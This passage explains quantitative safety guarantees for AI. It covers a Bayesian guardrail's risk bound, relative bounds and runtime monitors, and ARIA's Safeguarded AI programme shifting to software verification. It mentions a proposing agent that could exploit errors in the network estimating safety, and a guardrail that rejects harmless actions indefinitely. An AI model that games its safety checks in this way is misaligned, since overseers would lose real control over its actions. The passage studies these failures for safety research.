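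The guarantee can fail with probability δ, so the total risk of one accepted action is at most the guardrail's threshold plus δ. A risk bound of about 10⁻⁹ therefore requires a δ of about 10⁻⁹. With 1,024 theories that are equally likely at first, α must be below 10⁻¹², and a theory with a posterior of only 10⁻¹² can block an action.

When observations are independent, each one reduces the ratio of a false theory's posterior to the true theory's by a roughly constant factor on average. If the logarithm of this ratio falls by 0.01 per observation, about 2,800 observations are enough to bring the ratio down to 10⁻¹². But more data of the same kind cannot rule out false theories that differ from the truth only about an action nobody has tried, so these theories can make the guardrail reject harmless actions indefinitely. The paper lists this overcaution as an open problem and suggests that a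 mentor could demonstrate safe behaviour.

Its experiment shows the trade-off at much larger probabilities. An agent chooses among ten actions with uncertain rewards, and a reward above a limit causes an explosion that ends the episode. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely caused explosions but earned little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. Each setting ran for 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps. Even if there had been no explosions, the results would show only that the risk per episode was below 0.0003, with 95% confidence.

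The theorem also requires the true theory to be among the candidates, with a prior above 0. A claim of 10⁻⁹ therefore needs an argument that the whole list of theories is adequate, which raises Ord and colleagues' problem again at a higher level. Exact posteriors usually can't be computed, so a neural network would have to estimate them. The paper warns that the agent proposing the actions might learn to exploit the network's mistakes. If the estimator wrongly approves one harmful action in a million, an agent that searches through millions of actions for a high reward may choose that one, so the error rate on random actions is a poor measure of the risk.

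### Relative claims and monitors

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds Safeguarded AI, a programme on mathematical guarantees. One example of a specification in the programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026), is an upper bound on the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. A relative bound can be much easier to support than an absolute one.

Suppose a power grid has a background risk of 10⁻⁵ that a controller's action does not affect. No valid upper bound on the total risk can be below 10⁻⁵, but the action may add far less. To bound the added risk, an analyst can run two copies of the program on the same random draws, one with the action and one without. The added risk is at most the probability that harm occurs only in the copy with the action. If the analysis proves that this probability is at most 10⁻⁹, an error in the background risk does not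 matter because it affects both copies equally, but an error about the action's effects still matters.

A relative bound can also be too easy to meet. If doing nothing leads to a blackout with probability 0.5, an action that leaves the probability at 0.5 satisfies any relative threshold. The specification then needs a safer baseline, such as a tested backup controller.

Monitoring addresses assumptions that stop being true after the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues want self-driving cars to check during operation whether the world model's assumptions hold, and to switch to a backup if they do not. Ammann also includes checks that observations remain consistent with the model. In the earlier example, model error contributed a risk of 10⁻⁵. If a monitor catches 99% of those errors in time and the backup then always prevents harm, the contribution falls to 10⁻⁷. That is still a hundred times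 the threshold, and the 99% figure must itself be supported by evidence.

Monitors work best on frequent events. If a channel's loss rate doubles from 1% to 2%, 2,000 transmissions will contain about 40 losses instead of 20, which is a clear warning. If the probability of a catastrophe rises from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷, counting catastrophes gives no warning before the first one. An analyst therefore has to identify the assumptions about frequent, measurable events that the low probability depends on, and monitor those. Errors that nobody anticipated are the hardest to catch because nobody designed a check for them.

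### Safeguarded AI in 2026

ARIA's programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers". Ammann says the programme has moved away from this plan because AI advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers became less likely. ARIA moved £18 million from specialised machine learning to tools for modelling and proof. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models would probably soon provide many of the required abilities anyway.

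According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, the agency also dropped a planned second phase of applications in systems that control physical equipment, although existing projects will run to completion. It is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, which test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure.

The gap between model and world is smaller for software because the proof can be about the code that will run. Ammann cites the seL4 microkernel, the verified core of an operating system, which withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter. But Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware, which the proofs did not cover.

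These projects mostly aim to prove that software is correct, which is a different task from bounding a small probability of catastrophe. Work on probabilities continues in the theory strand, where ARIA funds a University of Kent project on quantitative analysis of probabilistic programs whose functions can take other functions as inputs. Ammann's thesis also lists supermartingale certificates among the kinds of evidence the new tools should support. The programme is due to end in late 2027.
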